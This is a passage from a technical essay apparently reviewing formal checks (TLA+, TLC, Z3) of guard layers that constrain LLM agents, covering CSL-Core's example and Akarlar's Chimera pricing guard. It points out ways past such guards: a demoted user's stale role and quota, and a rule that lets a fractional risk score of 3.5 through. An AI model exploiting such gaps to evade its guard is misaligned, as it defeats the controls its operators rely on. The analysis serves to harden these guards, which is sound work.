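Something similar could happen with CSL-Core's integration example. The program passes the user's role and remaining request quota to the guard when it wraps the agent's tools, so that the language model can't alter them. The developers label the quota "Dynamic limits", but in the example as written, Python reads both values only once, during wrapping. Unless the program wraps the tools again, a demoted user keeps the old role and the quota never goes down. A TLC model could expose this if it had separate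 variables for the real quota and the guard's copy, and a step that changes only the real quota.

One can test whether TLC adds anything by using the solver to look for a combination of values within the declared ranges that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds in any order of events, and TLC's search is unnecessary. If there is one and TLC still finds no violation, the steps must exclude it. Someone then has to read the step formula to see whether this is because the real system behaves that way, or only because the translator copied the property into the model.

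### The published demonstration

The documentation shows the result of one TLC run. The model has two agent tiers, three task types (READ, WRITE and ANALYZE) and risk scores from 0 to 5, which makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 combinations. All three properties hold. But the output lists 288 states beside each property and 144 states in the summary, and the documentation doesn't explain either number.

The figures 288 and 144 may be TLC's counts of generated and distinct states. *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* describes how TLC checks each state it generates against those it has already met, so a state reached in two ways counts as two generated states but one distinct state. If so, the model can't let every variable take any value at each step, because each of the 144 start states would then have 144 successors, and TLC would generate 144 + 144 × 144 = 20,880 states rather than 288.

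This still doesn't show that the steps change the state. The numbers fit a model with 144 start states in which the only step changes nothing, because each state then generates one copy of itself, but they fit a model with real steps equally well. A common teaching example in TLA+ is a clock that can start at any hour from 1 to 12 and advances one hour at each step. TLC generates 24 states for it, 12 of them distinct, which is the same ratio.

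This reading also doesn't explain why there are 144 distinct states instead of 36. Two extra true-or-false variables would account for the factor of four, but the printed table lists only the three variables. More importantly, it is still unclear whether the model describes sequences at all. A user can find out for a particular file by saving the TLA+ model with the option `--export-tla` and checking whether the new values in its step formula depend on the old ones.

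The property name `no_destructive_ops` raises another doubt, because none of the three task types is obviously destructive. If the rule forbids deletions, it holds only because the model contains none. Glama, a directory of tools for AI assistants, also lists a second demonstration that contains deliberate violations and so shows that the check can fail. The length of its counterexamples would also be informative, because if each consists of a single state, the order of events plays no part in them.

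The output ends with a "proof hash", a short code computed from some data. Such a code can help detect changes to a file, but unlike the certificates Philipp obtained from Z3, it doesn't let anyone check the proof.

### Scores between the whole numbers

Even a perfect search of this demonstration would cover only six risk scores. Suppose the designer wants every score above 3 to require the PREMIUM tier, but writes:

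```
WHEN risk_score >= 4
THEN agent_tier MUST BE "PREMIUM"
```

For whole numbers, "above 3" and "at least 4" mean the same thing, so neither TLC nor a Z3 query with an integer score can find the mistake. If the scorer returns 3.5 for an agent in the STANDARD tier, the rule doesn't apply and the request passes. A query with a real-valued score would immediately return a counterexample such as 3.5. Checking only whole numbers is enough if the program rounds each score before the guard checks it, but rounding 3.5 down to 3 would still let the same request through.

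CSL-Core's syntax specification allows a fractional range, such as `risk_score: 0.0..1.0`, which it describes as a float. It doesn't specify whether Z3 works with real or floating-point numbers. TLC can't search such a range directly.

For large numeric domains, one line of a diagram in the documentation mentions predicate abstraction, which groups values by yes-or-no questions. The DELETE rule would need only two groups of levels (below 4, and 4 or more), which would reduce the 18 requests to six. The documentation doesn't specify how the tool chooses its questions, whether it covers fractional ranges, or whether the abstraction is sound. If the tool only picked one number from each group, that could be enough for comparisons with a fixed limit, but it could fail for rules that add two variables, which the language allows. The demonstration doesn't clarify this, because its table lists all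 six risk scores separately.

### The TLA+ model of Chimera's guard

Akarlar's TLA+ model of the guard that corrects Chimera's weekly proposals took about 40 hours, including the TLC check. This model does describe sequences, because the price after a step depends on the price before it. The count of 174,268,417 generated states is consistent with this. It equals 24 × 7,261,184 plus one, which fits a single start state and 24 choices (four price changes times six budgets) every week until the end of the year.

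The search still adds little to what a solver could prove from one step. Akarlar checked four invariants: the price stays above cost by a safety margin, the price stays below a ceiling, the advertising budget stays below its cap, and the budget rises by no more than a fixed amount per week. The guard's last operation enforces the price floor and ceiling, so the two price invariants don't depend on earlier weeks.

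The guard's limit on weekly price changes does depend on the previous price, and it isn't among the four invariants. The guard first restricts the change to between −40% and +50%, and only then applies the floor and the ceiling. Could this last correction push the price past the weekly limit? Let *p* be the old price, *m* the floor, *M* the ceiling and *q* the price after the first restriction, so that 0.6*p* ≤ *q* ≤ 1.5*p*. If *m* ≤ *p* ≤ *M*, there are three cases:

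1. If *q* > *M*, the new price is *M*. Since *p* ≤ *M* < *q*, the price rises by less than the restriction allowed.
2. If *q* < *m*, the new price is *m*. Since *q* < *m* ≤ *p*, it falls by less than the restriction allowed.
3. Otherwise the new price is *q*, which is within the limit.

The weekly limit therefore holds for every real-valued proposal if the old price was between floor and ceiling. Each step keeps the price in that range for the next one, but the first week depends on the starting price. For the simulations, Akarlar gives a starting price of 10 dollars and a unit cost of 50. If the 10 isn't a misprint, the floor raises the price more than fivefold in the first week, and none of the four invariants would detect it.

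The experiment compared three agents in a simulated shop over 52 weeks, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had no guard, one had the guard, and the full Chimera also had a statistical model that predicted how a decision would affect profit and customers' trust. Akarlar ran them with balanced instructions and with instructions that favoured either sales volume or profit margins. Their total profits were:

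| Agent | Balanced | Volume | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | $1.34 million | −$99,000 | $1.62 million |
| With the guard | $1.69 million | $658,000 | $1.69 million |
| Full Chimera | $1.89 million | $1.52 million | $1.96 million |

Under the volume instructions, the unguarded model proposed prices below cost 43 times in 52 weeks. As expected, neither guarded agent broke a limit in any run, because the guard corrects every proposal. The guard turned the loss into a profit, and the prediction model, which TLC did not check, raised that profit to $1.52 million.

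Akarlar acknowledges that the results come from one simulated business and one fixed random seed. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so a gap as small as the one between $1.69 million and $1.89 million could be partly luck. The simulated shop also had no competitors, and the prediction model learned from simulated data of the same kind as the test. Akarlar warns that the model's predictions may get worse if a real market behaves differently.
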